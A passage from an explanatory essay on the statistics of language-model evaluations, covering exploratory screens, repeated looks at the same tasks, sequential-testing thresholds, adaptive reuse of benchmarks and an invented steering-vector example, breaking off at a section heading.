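# Exploratory and confirmatory evaluation of language models: second looks, reused tasks and unadjusted comparisons

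## What a screen is and what its result can be used for

An evaluation of a language model is an experiment that measures how the model behaves on a set of prompts or problems. Researchers use evaluations to compare models and to find out whether a change to a single model, such as a new instruction or an adjustment to its internal computations, alters what it writes. When they have several candidate changes, they often start with a screen, a small and inexpensive evaluation used to look for an effect worth testing properly. They may then run a confirmatory test, for which they fix the hypothesis, data and decision rule before seeing any outcome that could influence those choices.

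A screen and a confirmatory test can produce the same result, for example a gain of 6 points with a p-value of 0.034, but the screen's result is weaker evidence. Three practices weaken it: testing again on tasks whose results the team already knows, scoring replies against a measure that the team fitted on a separate batch of replies, and comparing several strengths of a change with one baseline as if each comparison were the only one. How much they weaken it depends on what the result would mean without them.

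### From tasks to a difference

An evaluation task is one prompt or problem. The model writes a reply, and a scoring rule (an answer key, a human judge or another model) turns the reply into a number. Each condition in the comparison is called an arm. The baseline arm is the unchanged model, and every other arm is the model with some version of the change. An arm's score is its average over the tasks, and the estimated effect is the difference between that score and the baseline's.

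The difference is exact for those tasks and those replies, but hardly anyone cares about those tasks in particular. A team that tries to make a model more candid, and checks this on 60 prompts, wants to know whether the model will be more candid on the prompts that users send next month. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, assumes that the tasks are a random draw from a much larger, unseen "super-population" of tasks, and estimates the average score over that population. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, likewise treats the score as a noisy estimate of a population quantity.

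A researcher may also care only about performance on the tasks tested. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, distinguish "benchmark accuracy", which is performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. According to NIST's *New Report*, the institute's summary of that work, two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, because the interval for generalized accuracy has to allow for chance in which questions were included. Benchmark accuracy makes sense as the target for something like a driving theory test with a published list of questions. A screen for a useful change is nearly always meant to measure generalized accuracy.

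Treating the tasks as a random draw is an assumption, and a generous one when one researcher wrote them in an afternoon. Such tasks are drawn from something like "prompts this person would think of", and no statistical formula can make the result apply to a wider population.

### Standard error, p-value and false-positive rate

Two kinds of luck enter an arm's average. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates them. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different replies to the same task; run-to-run noise is a plainer name for it. Data noise comes from having drawn these tasks and not others. The two add up, and in Miller's notation the variance of the average over $n$ tasks is

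$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat{\mu}) = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x) + \mathbb{E}[\sigma_i^2]}{n}$$

where $x$ is the model's expected score on a task, which varies from task to task, and $\sigma_i^2$ is the variance of its replies to task $i$. Collecting more replies per task shrinks only the second term. Miller works through a case with right-or-wrong scoring and difficulties spread evenly from 0 to 1. There the task term is 1/12 and the reply term 1/6, so that endless repetition would remove two thirds of the variance and leave the last third untouched. Only more tasks reduce that part.

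Data noise is easy to overlook because it persists even when a model always gives the same reply. Wang gives the example of two models with no run-to-run noise that take a test of 100 true-or-false questions. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. A's score across different draws of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of about 5, so B's lead of 2 is very weak evidence that B is better.

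The standard error is the square root of the variance above. In plain words, it is the typical distance between the average a team measured and the average it would find over the whole population of tasks. The team estimates it by dividing the standard deviation of the task scores by $\sqrt{n}$. For a difference between two arms the errors combine as

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2}$$

and the difference plus or minus 1.96 of these standard errors gives the usual 95% interval. This formula ignores the fact that both arms usually answer the same tasks. Where the two arms tend to score low on the same tasks, Miller recommends taking the difference task by task, which cancels the shared difficulty and gives a smaller standard error. Wang's figures for HumanEval, a coding benchmark of 164 problems, show the size of the gain: a typical standard error of 6 points falls to 4 with pairing, and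 to 1 or 2 with pairing and many replies per problem.

Dividing the difference by its standard error gives a z-score, which determines the p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as far from zero as the observed one if the change had no effect. People often misread it as the probability that the effect is a fluke. The false-positive rate is the share of tests that come out "significant" when the change has no effect. A team that declares an effect whenever p is below 0.05 accepts a false-positive rate of 5%.

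That 5% holds only if the team ran a single test, chose the test and its scoring method without seeing the data, and used tasks that are independent draws from the population. Comparing four strengths of a change with a baseline breaks the first condition. Returning to the same tasks with a new measure after the old one gave a disappointing result breaks the second, even if the team fitted the new measure on other replies. Rerunning the old tasks also leaves the sample of tasks unchanged, so the second result is not independent of the first.

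Results within a single run may also not be independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension benchmark, has 9,622 questions about only 588 groups of text, and answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. When Miller accounted for this with real model scores, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 points. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats several paraphrases of one question as a single unit for the same reason, and cites a finding by Messing (2026) that standard errors in typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a count in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics.

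### Exploratory and confirmatory research

The condition about having seen the data is older than language models. In 1956 the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published an article that later appeared in English as *The meaning of "significance" for different types of research* (de Groot, 2014). He argued that researchers may run statistical tests in exploratory work as long as they realize that the tests "do not have evidential impact". *Back to the Future* (Zwaan, 2014) summarizes his reasoning. Researchers who explore a dataset try things and keep what looks promising, so they inevitably also keep chance patterns that look like effects, and nobody can then say exactly what the p-value means.

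De Groot did not think this conclusion was new even then. Busato (2024) reports that De Groot also considered exploration virtually useless unless precise hypotheses and tests follow.

The American statistician John Tukey was much fonder of exploring. His 1980 article *We Need Both Exploratory and Confirmatory* argues that neither approach is enough alone, and Hagen (2018) quotes it at length in *Data dredging is the Dionysian soul of science*. For Tukey, a truly confirmatory study almost always has a single main question. The study's design, data collection, monitoring and analysis together specify that question. Finding the question and learning how to measure the answer take a lot of exploratory work.

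Eric-Jan Wagenmakers, who later led the translation of de Groot, brought the matter back in 2012 with colleagues in *An Agenda for Purely Confirmatory Research*. Their complaint was that psychologists almost never commit themselves to a method of analysis before they see the data. They are then free to tune the method until it gives the result they want, and a reader of the finished paper can hardly tell how much tuning went on. As Höfler, Scherbaum and colleagues (2022), in *Means to valuable exploration*, relate, the 2012 article describes a continuum, with hypotheses found in the data at one end and a complete plan made before the first participant at the other. Höfler and colleagues draw the line where a threshold for evidence applies and the data have had no influence on its choice or its use. (Whether exploratory results really are weaker is itself in dispute.)

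Most screens of language models fall somewhere in the middle of that continuum. The team usually has a hypothesis and a fixed set of tasks, but remains free to pick the best variant and to change the measure.

### What a screen is good for

The most obvious use of a screen is choosing what to test. If there are five variants of an instruction and the budget covers one large test, the variant with the best screen result is a sensible pick, whatever its p-value. A wrong pick wastes that test, but the test will reveal the mistake. Small screens do lead to bad picks, though. Hagen warns that exploring small, noisy data sets leads to dead ends and that pilot studies can be worse than useless. This seems too strong when a task costs cents and doesn't require months of fieldwork, but the same arithmetic applies.

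A screen also catches broken set-ups, which may be its best use. The simplest check compares two batches of replies from the same unchanged model. There is no effect to find, so a clear difference points to a fault in the sampling, the scoring or the standard error. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* includes such a null test, adapted from an earlier instrument by Kaplan (2026). That instrument also used positive controls, which are conditions with an effect the researchers already knew about. If a scorer misses those effects, its results can't be used to rule out unknown ones.

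Some faults show up only when a team varies the strength of a change. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) steered several models towards a behaviour at increasing strengths. In one model, working as a tool-using agent, the measured response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and fell to about zero at 43, by which point the model's output was no longer coherent. A curve fitted through those points produced the largest positive shift in the study, which Pinto discarded as an artifact. Finding such faults early is valuable and requires no claim about a false-positive rate.

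### An invented example

A steering vector is the typical example of a change that can be applied at different strengths. It is a direction in a model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers find this direction by contrasting activations that go with a trait and activations that go with its absence. While the model writes, they multiply the direction by a coefficient, which sets the strength, and add the result to the activations.

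A dose is the strength of an intervention, which for steering is the coefficient. Changing the dose can reverse a result. Pinto compared the effect of steering on models working as agents with its effect in plain chat. In all five cases that could be scored, the agent effect was larger at some doses and smaller at others.

Suppose a team has a steering vector meant to make a model more candid about what it does not know. The team writes 60 tasks and picks four doses, which makes five arms with the baseline. In a first look, it scores the replies with a rough measure of candour and finds no clear difference between any dose and the baseline.

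The team suspects the measure, so it fits a profile on 200 development replies, which are set aside for building the measure and never scored as results. A profile is a description of a kind of reply that the team uses to score new replies. To fit this one, the team converts each development reply into a list of numbers representing its text features, then averages the lists for candid and evasive replies separately. The profile is the direction from one average to the other. A new reply gets a score from 0 to 100 based on how far it falls along that direction.

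Then comes the second look, a further test on tasks whose earlier results the team knows. The model writes new replies to the same 60 tasks, at the same four doses and at baseline, and the team scores them against the new profile. The scores within an arm have a standard deviation of about 15.5 points, which over 60 tasks makes a standard error of 2 points per arm. Each difference from baseline then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} = 2.83$ points. (To keep the arithmetic short, the example assumes that scores in different arms are uncorrelated, so pairing would gain nothing. Real arms on shared tasks usually do correlate.)

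| Dose, from weakest to strongest | Difference from baseline | 95% interval | z | Unadjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1 | −4.5 to +6.5 | 0.35 | 0.72 |
| 2 | +6 | +0.5 to +11.5 | 2.12 | 0.034 |
| 3 | +2 | −3.5 to +7.5 | 0.71 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0 | −5.5 to +5.5 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

"Unadjusted" means the team computed each p-value as if its test were the only one. In a screen of this size, a difference has to reach about 5.5 points before p drops below 0.05, and a dose with a true gain of 3 points would reach that threshold in only about 18% of such screens. The three flat rows are therefore weak evidence that those doses have no effect, and a first look of similar precision would also have been weak evidence.

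Dose 2 is the natural candidate for a test on fresh tasks, which are tasks the team has not used or seen results on in any earlier step of the study. Interpreting the p-value of 0.034 before that test is harder. It would have its standard meaning if dose 2 had been the only dose and the team had settled on the profile before seeing any results on these 60 tasks.

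## Testing again on the same tasks with an unchanged method

The easiest way to follow up a screen is to run it again. The team leaves the model, the doses and the scoring as they were and takes a second look at the same tasks. It can rescore the replies it already has, it can have the model write new ones, or it can go on collecting data and testing until a test comes out positive. (If the team changes its measure or its doses because of the first result, that is adaptive reuse, and the error rates below no longer hold.)

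Rescoring the same replies adds the least new evidence. With an answer key, the scores come out the same. A judge model may score the same reply differently on another pass, and averaging several passes evens out that variation but doesn't remove a bias. Arawjo points to evidence that judge models favour longer and more confident replies. If a dose makes replies longer, a judge with that bias will give them higher scores on every pass. This can happen even when the judge's scores agree closely with those of human raters. In one of Arawjo's demonstrations, a judge in "substantial agreement" with people produces a finding that looks very significant but is entirely false. Arawjo proposes having people label a small sample of the replies, estimating the judge's bias from those labels and correcting the comparison for it.

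### Testing until a result turns up

Repeated testing of accumulating data is an old problem in clinical trials, where doctors want to stop early if a drug plainly works. Suppose a team is testing a change that has no effect. If it tests at p < 0.05 halfway through and, finding nothing significant, tests again on the full data, it has two chances of a false positive. Armitage, McPherson and Rowe showed in 1969 how this raises the false-positive rate. *Lecture 4* (2023), from a University of Washington course on clinical trials, tabulates the rates for equally spaced looks: 8.3% for two, 10.7% for three, 14.2% for five and 24.8% for twenty.

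Two looks give a false-positive rate below 10% because the second test includes the data from the first. The z-scores at the two looks have a correlation of $\sqrt{s/t}$, where $s$ and $t$ are the shares of the data available at the first and second look. Looking at half the data and then all of it therefore gives a correlation of 0.71. The less the looks overlap, the closer the false-positive rate gets to that of two tests on separate data. In the lecture's example, looking after 10 observations and again after 10,000 gives a rate of about 9.75%.

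The false-positive rate keeps rising toward 100% with more looks, so a team that never stops testing will eventually get a positive result. *Sequential Analysis*, a textbook chapter, cites rates of 37.4% for 100 looks and 53% for 1,000. The problem also arises in practice. *How Not To Run an A/B Test* mentions software for website experiments that stopped an experiment automatically once the result was significant, and calculates a false-positive rate of 26.1% for a case with a test after every observation.

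### Thresholds for planned looks

A team that knows in advance it will look more than once can keep the overall rate at 5% by demanding more at each look. These are the z-scores it needs when the first look comes at half the data and the second at all of it:

| Method | First look | Second look |
|---|---|---|
| No correction (overall rate 8.3%) | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| Pocock | 2.178 | 2.178 |
| O'Brien-Fleming | 2.796 | 1.977 |
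| Alpha spending, O'Brien-Fleming type | 2.96 | 1.97 |
| Always-valid test (60, then 120 tasks) | 3.20 | 3.30 |

Pocock's method uses the same threshold at each look. With two looks, it corresponds to a p-value of 0.0294, slightly more lenient than the 0.025 from splitting the 5% in two, because the method accounts for the overlap in the data. O'Brien and Fleming's threshold starts high and falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{i}$ at look $i$, which leaves the last look close to the ordinary 1.96. A team that ends up collecting all its data therefore faces a less strict final threshold than under Pocock's method. According to the manual for Stata's *gsbounds*, a command that computes such thresholds, a trial with five looks needs up to 22.9% more participants than a single-look trial under Pocock's method, and up to 2.8% more under O'Brien and Fleming's. According to the University of Washington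 lecture, Pocock recommends against his own procedure.

Both methods need a fixed number of looks at fixed points. Alpha spending, which Lan and DeMets introduced in 1983, replaces the schedule with a budget. DeMets and Lan (1994), in *Interim Analysis*, describe experience with clinical trials as the motivation. The team chooses a function for how much of the error rate it may have used up by the time it has a share $t$ of the data. The most popular one, for a one-sided test at level $\alpha$, is

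$$\alpha^*(t) = 2\left\{1 - \Phi\left(\frac{z_{\alpha/2}}{\sqrt{t}}\right)\right\}$$

where $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function and $z_{\alpha/2}$ is the z-score that chance exceeds with probability $\alpha/2$. At $t = 1$ the function equals $\alpha$, so the team has then spent everything. For $\alpha = 0.025$, which is one side of a two-sided 5% test, it allows 0.0015 at the halfway point. If the first look comes earlier than planned, the team puts in the actual $t$ and gets a stricter threshold. The lecture works through a trial that plans for 200 deaths and first looks after 58 of them, where the threshold is 4.00.

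Always-valid tests do away with the schedule altogether: their error rate holds however often the team looks and whenever it stops. One way to build such a test uses the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. When there is no effect, the chance that this ratio ever reaches 20, over an endless series of looks, is at most 1 in 20. For normally distributed data with a known spread, and a possible effect whose prior distribution is normal around zero with that same spread, the formula in de Heide and Grünwald (2017), in *Why optional stopping is a problem for Bayesians*, comes to

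$$BF = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n+1}}\exp\left(\frac{n z^2}{2(n+1)}\right)$$

after $n$ observations. Setting it to 20 gives the last row of the table. A different prior would give different thresholds, but freedom to look at any time always costs something. Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff (2024), in *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance*, take another route. They require significance at several looks before declaring a result, which allows a less strict threshold at each, and they extend this to experiments with no planned end.

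I'd expect none of this to matter much for a quick screen if it were planned, because a team that can score 120 tasks in an hour has little reason to stop at 60.

Planned looks make more sense for agent tasks that take hours each. With two looks under Pocock's method, a design with 90% power needs at most 10% more data than a single test, and 22% less on average if the effect is as large as the team assumed, according to the figures in *Sequential Analysis*.

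But most second looks are unplanned. *Sequential Analysis* warns that even alpha spending fails if the timing of the looks depends on the data. A team that tested its first result at the ordinary 1.96 has also used up the whole 5% already, so no threshold at the second look can bring the overall false-positive rate back to 5%. Choosing the correction after seeing the result doesn't help either. At the second of two planned looks, a z-score of 2.12, like that of dose 2 in the invented example, would pass O'Brien and Fleming's threshold of 1.977 but fail Pocock's of 2.178, and at the first look it would fail both.

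### Why two looks at the same tasks agree

The rates for accumulating data assume that every batch brings new, independent observations. If a result is meant to hold for other tasks, each batch needs new tasks, because new replies to old tasks are only partly new observations.

Let the measured effect of a dose on task $i$ be

$$d_i = \mu + t_i + e_i$$

Here $\mu$ is the average effect over the whole population of tasks, and $t_i$ is the amount by which the effect on this task differs from that average. The last term, $e_i$, is run-to-run noise. Call the variance of $t_i$ across tasks $T$ and the variance of $e_i$ $R$. The average over $n$ tasks then has variance $(T+R)/n$. In a second look the model writes new replies, so every $e_i$ is new, but every $t_i$ is the same as before. The two estimates share a component with variance $T/n$, and their correlation is

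$$\rho = \frac{T/n}{(T+R)/n} = \frac{T}{T+R}$$

The number of tasks cancels out. A bigger screen is more precise, but a rerun of it is no more independent.

Suppose the results of the two looks have a correlation of 0.75, the dose has no average effect, and the first look is significantly positive by chance. The second look would then be significantly positive 2.5% of the time on fresh tasks, but about 38% of the time on the same tasks. The rate is higher because the second look draws new replies but keeps the lucky draw of tasks that helped produce the first result.

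The chance of a false positive, in either direction, on at least one of the two looks is about 8%. That is close to the rate for accumulating data and a little below the 9.75% for two looks on separate sets of tasks. This rate is not unusual, but reusing the tasks makes false positives more likely to come in pairs, which can be mistaken for replications.

A second positive result from the same tasks is much weaker evidence of a real effect than one from fresh tasks. If a dose has either no effect or a true effect large enough to give a significant positive result 80% of the time, a second positive on fresh tasks multiplies the odds in favour of the real effect by 0.80/0.025, or 32. On the same tasks, a positive result would repeat about 90% of the time if the effect were real and 38% of the time if the first result were due to chance, so a second positive multiplies the odds by only 2.4.

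In the invented example, dose 2 gained 6 points with a standard error of 2.83. Suppose the team reruns it with the same profile, the correlation is 0.75, and the dose has no average effect in the population. The rerun would still show an average gain of 4.5 points. The gain would be above zero about 99% of the time and significantly above zero about 29% of the time. On fresh tasks, the expected gain would be zero. The rerun does provide good evidence that dose 2 raises scores on those 60 tasks, which would be enough if the team cared only about them.

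### What more replies can and cannot do

Whether 0.75 is realistic depends on the evaluation and on the number of replies per task. With $K$ replies to each task in each arm, the noise term falls to $R/K$ and $T$ does not change.

Wang measured both components for many pairs of models. On MATH500, a benchmark of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from the choice of tasks is typically less than half of that from run-to-run noise. The variance $R$ is then at least four times $T$, so with one reply per task the correlation between two looks is at most 0.2. The table shows what happens when $R$ is exactly four times $T$ and a team collects more replies in each look.

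| Replies per task | Standard error of one look (one reply = 1) | Correlation between looks | Chance that a false positive repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 12 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 38% |
| 36 | 0.47 | 0.90 | 59% |

The standard error never falls below 0.45, however many replies the model writes. As the number of replies grows, the looks agree more closely, whether or not the effect is real. A team that samples many replies per task will therefore find its second look reassuring but learn very little from it. A rerun is a much better test with one reply per task, though it's still no substitute for fresh tasks.

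The components vary a good deal. For two versions of a model trained from the same starting point, Wang found that the task component on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified was about a sixth of the run-to-run component. With one reply per task, the correlation is then about 0.03, and reaching 0.75 takes 108 replies per task. The components also depend on temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. On CRUXEval, another coding benchmark, run-to-run noise dominates at a temperature of 0.8 and the choice of tasks dominates at 0.2, though the total noise is about the same. Two looks therefore agree more at low temperature than at high temperature, for reasons unrelated to the effect.

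All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang leaves open whether the pattern holds for other kinds of test. A steering vector for candour might work well on medical questions and have the opposite effect on legal ones, which would make $T$ large. A team can estimate $T$ by collecting several replies per task and splitting the variance, with a correction for the small number of replies. Without that correction, the estimate includes some of the run-to-run noise. In Wang's check on MATH500 with five replies per task, the relative error was about 70%.

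A worse mistake is to leave $T$ out of the standard error, as some evaluators do when they run the same tasks several times and use the spread of the averages as their error bar. Wang criticizes the paper on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for command-line agents, for basing its confidence intervals on run-to-run noise alone. When the correlation is 0.75, run-to-run noise makes up a quarter of the variance, so such an interval is half as wide as it should be. A nominal 5% test of an effect on the population then has a false-positive rate of about 33%. More replies make this worse, because the interval keeps shrinking around the effect on these particular tasks.

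### The Bayesian objection

Many Bayesian statisticians think a second look needs no correction. They argue that two researchers with identical data have identical evidence, even if one fixed the sample size in advance and the other stopped when the result looked good. Edwards, Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that the rules for ending data collection are irrelevant to interpreting the data.

Rouder (2014), in *Optional stopping*, tested this by simulation. He generated data either from a hypothesis of no effect or from one with an effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and computed the posterior odds, the odds between the two hypotheses given the data. If those odds are accurate, then among experiments that end at 3.5 to 1 for no effect, about 3.5 times as many should come from the no-effect hypothesis as from the other. He counted 3,072 from the no-effect hypothesis and 858 from the other,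 or 3.6 to 1. The odds still matched the counts when he ran each experiment until the odds reached 10 to 1 either way or it had 25 observations. They also matched when he stopped at p < 0.05, although the significance test's false-positive rate in that simulation was 11.5% instead of 5%.

So Rouder's result doesn't contradict the figures from clinical trials. A false-positive rate describes a whole procedure, so it depends on when the procedure stops. Posterior odds measure how believable an effect is, given the observed data and a prior. Sanborn and Hills, whom Rouder was answering, accept in *Frequentist Implications of Optional Stopping on Bayesian Hypothesis Tests* that the Bayesian interpretation doesn't depend on the stopping rule, but they worry that a researcher can use the rule to make a desired result more likely.

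De Heide and Grünwald reply that Rouder's simulations draw the true effects from the same prior that the analysis uses, so the odds are right on average over that prior. Researchers mostly use default priors, which they choose for convenience and wouldn't bet on. De Heide and Grünwald find that, for most default priors, the odds are not right under optional stopping when the true parameter has a fixed value. For some priors, Rouder's check isn't possible. For example, a standard prior for an unknown spread doesn't add up to a finite total, so nobody can draw values from it. They conclude that only a Bayesian whose prior fairly represents her beliefs can claim to handle optional stopping fully.

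This matters for a screen because hardly anyone has a carefully chosen prior for the effect of a steering vector. With the default prior in the formula above, under which effects of 20 points are unremarkable, the 6-point gain at dose 2 has a Bayes factor of 1.2, which is practically no evidence. With a prior whose standard deviation is 5.5 points, the Bayes factor is 2.7. Neither is strong evidence, even though the gain has a p-value of 0.034.

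The objection covers a team that keeps collecting data with an unchanged method, on old tasks or new ones, and analyses everything together. It doesn't cover a team that reports only the look that came out positive, since the odds then rest on a selected part of the data. Nor does it apply to rescoring, which produces no new replies. The analysis also has to include $T$. Suppose a second look at dose 2 gives another gain of 6 points. With the narrower prior and a correlation of 0.75, the Bayes factor for both looks together rises from 2.7 to 3.5. If the team treats the new replies as coming from fresh tasks, it gets a Bayes factor of 18.

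## Changing the method after seeing the first result

After a disappointing first result, a team usually changes the scoring, drops a dose or rewrites an instruction, and then runs the new method on the same tasks. This adaptive reuse has the problems of plain repetition, and it also makes the new method depend on the tasks that are supposed to test it. The study of this added problem, called adaptive data analysis, began with *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014).

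### How luck gets into the method

In the invented example, the team fits its profile on development replies and never on the replies it scores, but the 60 tasks still influence the profile indirectly. The first result depends partly on which tasks the team happened to write, and it leads the team to distrust its measure and look for a new one. With 60 other tasks, the first look might have shown a clear gain, and the team would never have built a profile. When the team applies the profile to the old tasks, it tests the method on the same chance selection of tasks that led the team to build it.

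*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes changing the method after seeing a result as a sequence of steps on one dataset, where the analyst chooses each step based on the outputs of the earlier ones. Each step may be sound in the usual sense that, for any fixed earlier outputs, it rarely gives a misleading result on a fresh dataset. But the earlier outputs came from the same dataset, so the dataset is not fresh for the next step and the guarantee no longer applies.

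The effect can be large. Suppose the team uses the replies from its first look to compare dose 2 with the baseline on 20 text features, such as the rate of hedging words. Dose 2 has no average effect on any of them, and the features vary independently. About ten will shift towards candour by chance. The team builds its profile from those ten, with equal weights, and takes a second look at the same tasks. If each feature's results have a correlation of 0.75 between looks, the team will find a significant gain on the profile about 47% of the time, compared with 2.5% on fresh tasks. With a correlation of 0.2, the rate on the same tasks is about 7%. This can happen even if none of the ten features was significant in the first look, because small chance differences add up. Fitting the profile on development replies can't remove this bias if the team has already chosen the features.

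### Useless variables and random answers

The statistician David Freedman demonstrated something similar for regression in 1983. According to *Model selection bias and Freedman's paradox* (2010), he filled a table of 100 rows and 51 columns with random numbers, then treated one column as the outcome and the other 50 as possible explanations. An analyst who keeps only the variables that look promising and fits a second regression with them will find "significant" relationships in noise. If promising means p below 0.25, 12 or 13 of the 50 will pass by chance, and a fifth of those already have p below 0.05 in the first regression, whereas someone who sees only the second regression would expect one in twenty to be that low by chance.

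The usual protection is a holdout set, which is data that the analyst keeps back to check the final result, but it works only once. Dwork and colleagues modelled a synthetic experiment on Freedman's to show what happens when the analyst reuses it. The effect can be calculated for a similar set-up with 10,000 useless variables, random yes-or-no labels, and 10,000 examples each for training and holdout. The analyst keeps a variable if its correlation with the label exceeds one standard error in both sets, in the same direction. About 500 variables pass by luck. A classifier that adds them up, each with the sign of its correlation, gets about 63% of the holdout labels right but only 50% of new ones. The holdout score is too high because the analyst used the holdout set to choose the variables, even without training on it.

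An analyst can bias a test result using only the scores, without seeing the data. In a machine learning competition, participants submit predictions for a test set with hidden labels, and a public leaderboard shows each submission's score. In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) tried to bias such a leaderboard as much as possible with a given number of submissions. Their attacker submits random lists of labels, keeps those that score above one half, and then submits the majority vote of those lists. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (2017) recounts that with $k$ submissions and $n$ test examples, the expected error of the final list falls below one half by an amount of order $\sqrt{k/n}$. With 50 random lists and a test of 60 yes-or-no questions, the majority vote would get about 70% of the questions right.

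If the attacker had fixed all 50 lists beforehand, the leaderboard's worst error would grow only with $\sqrt{\log k}$, and a correction for 50 comparisons would cover it. That correction does not cover the last list, the majority vote, because it depends on all the earlier scores.

Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, shows a new score on the leaderboard only if it beats the previous best by some margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. A refined attack can still defeat it, but *Climbing a shaky ladder* reports that adding random noise, for example with a standard deviation of $3/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ test examples, mostly neutralizes the attack. This noise is small when $n$ is large, but with 60 tasks its standard deviation is 39 percentage points. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) states that the Ladder needs a million examples for a guaranteed error of 0.01, though it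 may do better in practice.

### Counting the possible histories

The Ladder works because it limits what a participant can learn. Dwork and colleagues give the general argument. If everything an analyst has learned from the data fits into $k$ bits, her next step has at most $2^k$ possible versions. If each version gives a misleading result with probability at most $\beta$, the one she takes does so with probability at most $2^k\beta$. Adaptive reuse can then be treated as an ordinary multiple-comparisons problem, as long as someone can count the comparisons.

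Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, do this count for systems that improve themselves. In these systems, a language model proposes changes, an evaluator tests them on a fixed set of tasks, and the next proposals build on whatever the evaluator accepted. In their method, REUSE, the evaluator withholds all scores and tells the proposer only which of its $K$ candidates it accepted, if any. Given the proposer's random choices and development data, the history of these decisions alone determines what it proposes next, so the tasks have no further influence. A test is therefore valid within each possible history, and the permitted error must then be divided among all of them.

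Before round $t$, suppose the evaluator has accepted $p$ changes. Those acceptances can fall in $\binom{t-1}{p}$ different sets of rounds, and each could have gone to any of $K$ candidates, which gives $\binom{t-1}{p}K^p$ histories. The current round has another $K$ candidates to test. Each comparison gets the error rate

$$\delta_{t,p} = \frac{\alpha}{t(t+1)\,(p+1)(p+2)} \times \frac{1}{K \times K^{p}\binom{t-1}{p}}$$

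where $\alpha$ is the error rate for the whole run. The first fraction gives each round and each number of acceptances its share of $\alpha$, and these shares add up to at most $\alpha$. The second fraction divides a share equally among the comparisons that could arise there. If the evaluator adds $\delta_{t,p}$ over all histories, candidates and rounds, the total is therefore at most $\alpha$. With probability at least $1-\alpha$, every accepted change is then a real improvement over the system it replaced.

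The significance level for each comparison shrinks quickly over the rounds. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and eight candidates, it is 0.0016 in the first round. By round 100, after three acceptances, there are about 80 million possible histories, and the level is roughly $4 \times 10^{-16}$.

Sun and colleagues tried this on Covertype, a dataset for predicting which type of forest covers a piece of land. A small language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, proposed up to eight changes per round to a conventional classifier, for 200 rounds. The evaluator used the same 2,000 or 10,000 examples throughout a run. They did 30 runs at each size, each with its own random seed. To check whether accepted changes were real improvements, they measured each one on 50,000 further examples that no method had access to, and counted an acceptance as false if the change did not improve the classifier's performance on those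 examples.

| Rule for accepting a change | False acceptances, 2,000 examples | Final gain (points) | False acceptances, 10,000 examples | Final gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best candidate, if it scores higher | 75 of about 390 | 7.04 | 71 of about 426 | 7.19 |
| Evolutionary search ("Elite") | 89 of about 429 | 6.72 | 59 of about 411 | 6.85 |
| Each test at 5% | 4 of about 192 | 6.45 | 3 of about 243 | 7.23 |
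| 5% divided by all 1,600 tests | 0 of about 39 | 2.35 | 0 of about 195 | 6.90 |
| REUSE | 0 of about 96 | 7.02 | 0 of about 177 | 7.19 |

The evolutionary search had the highest rate of false acceptances, 20.7%, and REUSE had none. Most of that reduction came from requiring any significance test at all, since a plain 5% test for each candidate cut the number of false acceptances to 4. Dividing the 5% by the number of tests cut it to zero without any allowance for adaptation. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that adaptive dependence itself caused many false acceptances here, or that counting histories was necessary to prevent them.

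With 2,000 examples, REUSE did much better than the simple division on final gain. The formula doesn't explain this, because if the evaluator tests all eight candidates in each round, REUSE's threshold is the stricter of the two from the first acceptance onwards.

### What the count gives for dose 2

The same reasoning applies to the invented example if someone else had run the first look and told the team only "none" or the number of one dose. The team could then have heard five different answers. Each would have led to some second look at four doses, whatever measure the team chose for it. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 possible comparisons and a threshold of 0.05/20 = 0.0025 for each. Dose 2, with a p-value of 0.034, is nowhere near it. It would have needed a gain of about 8.6 points instead of 6. (This leaves no room for a claim based on the first look. Counting its four comparisons as well makes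 24, and the threshold drops to 0.0021.)

The team doesn't have to say how it would have reacted to the other four answers, as long as the answer it got was the only thing it learned from the tasks.

But the team in the example ran the first look itself and saw the scores. Even if it saw only the four differences from baseline, each rounded to a whole number of points between −10 and +10, there were $21^4 = 194{,}481$ possible results. With that many, the threshold falls to about $6 \times 10^{-8}$, and a dose would have to gain about 15 points to pass. If the team also read the replies, there are far too many possible histories for any threshold to be usable, and 0.0025 is no longer an upper bound on how much the profile depends on the tasks.

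REUSE also assumes that, at the start, the tasks are independent of everything that shaped the search. This team wrote its own tasks, so it knew what they were about before it saw any result, and counting answers can't correct for that knowledge.

### Why heavily reused benchmarks have held up

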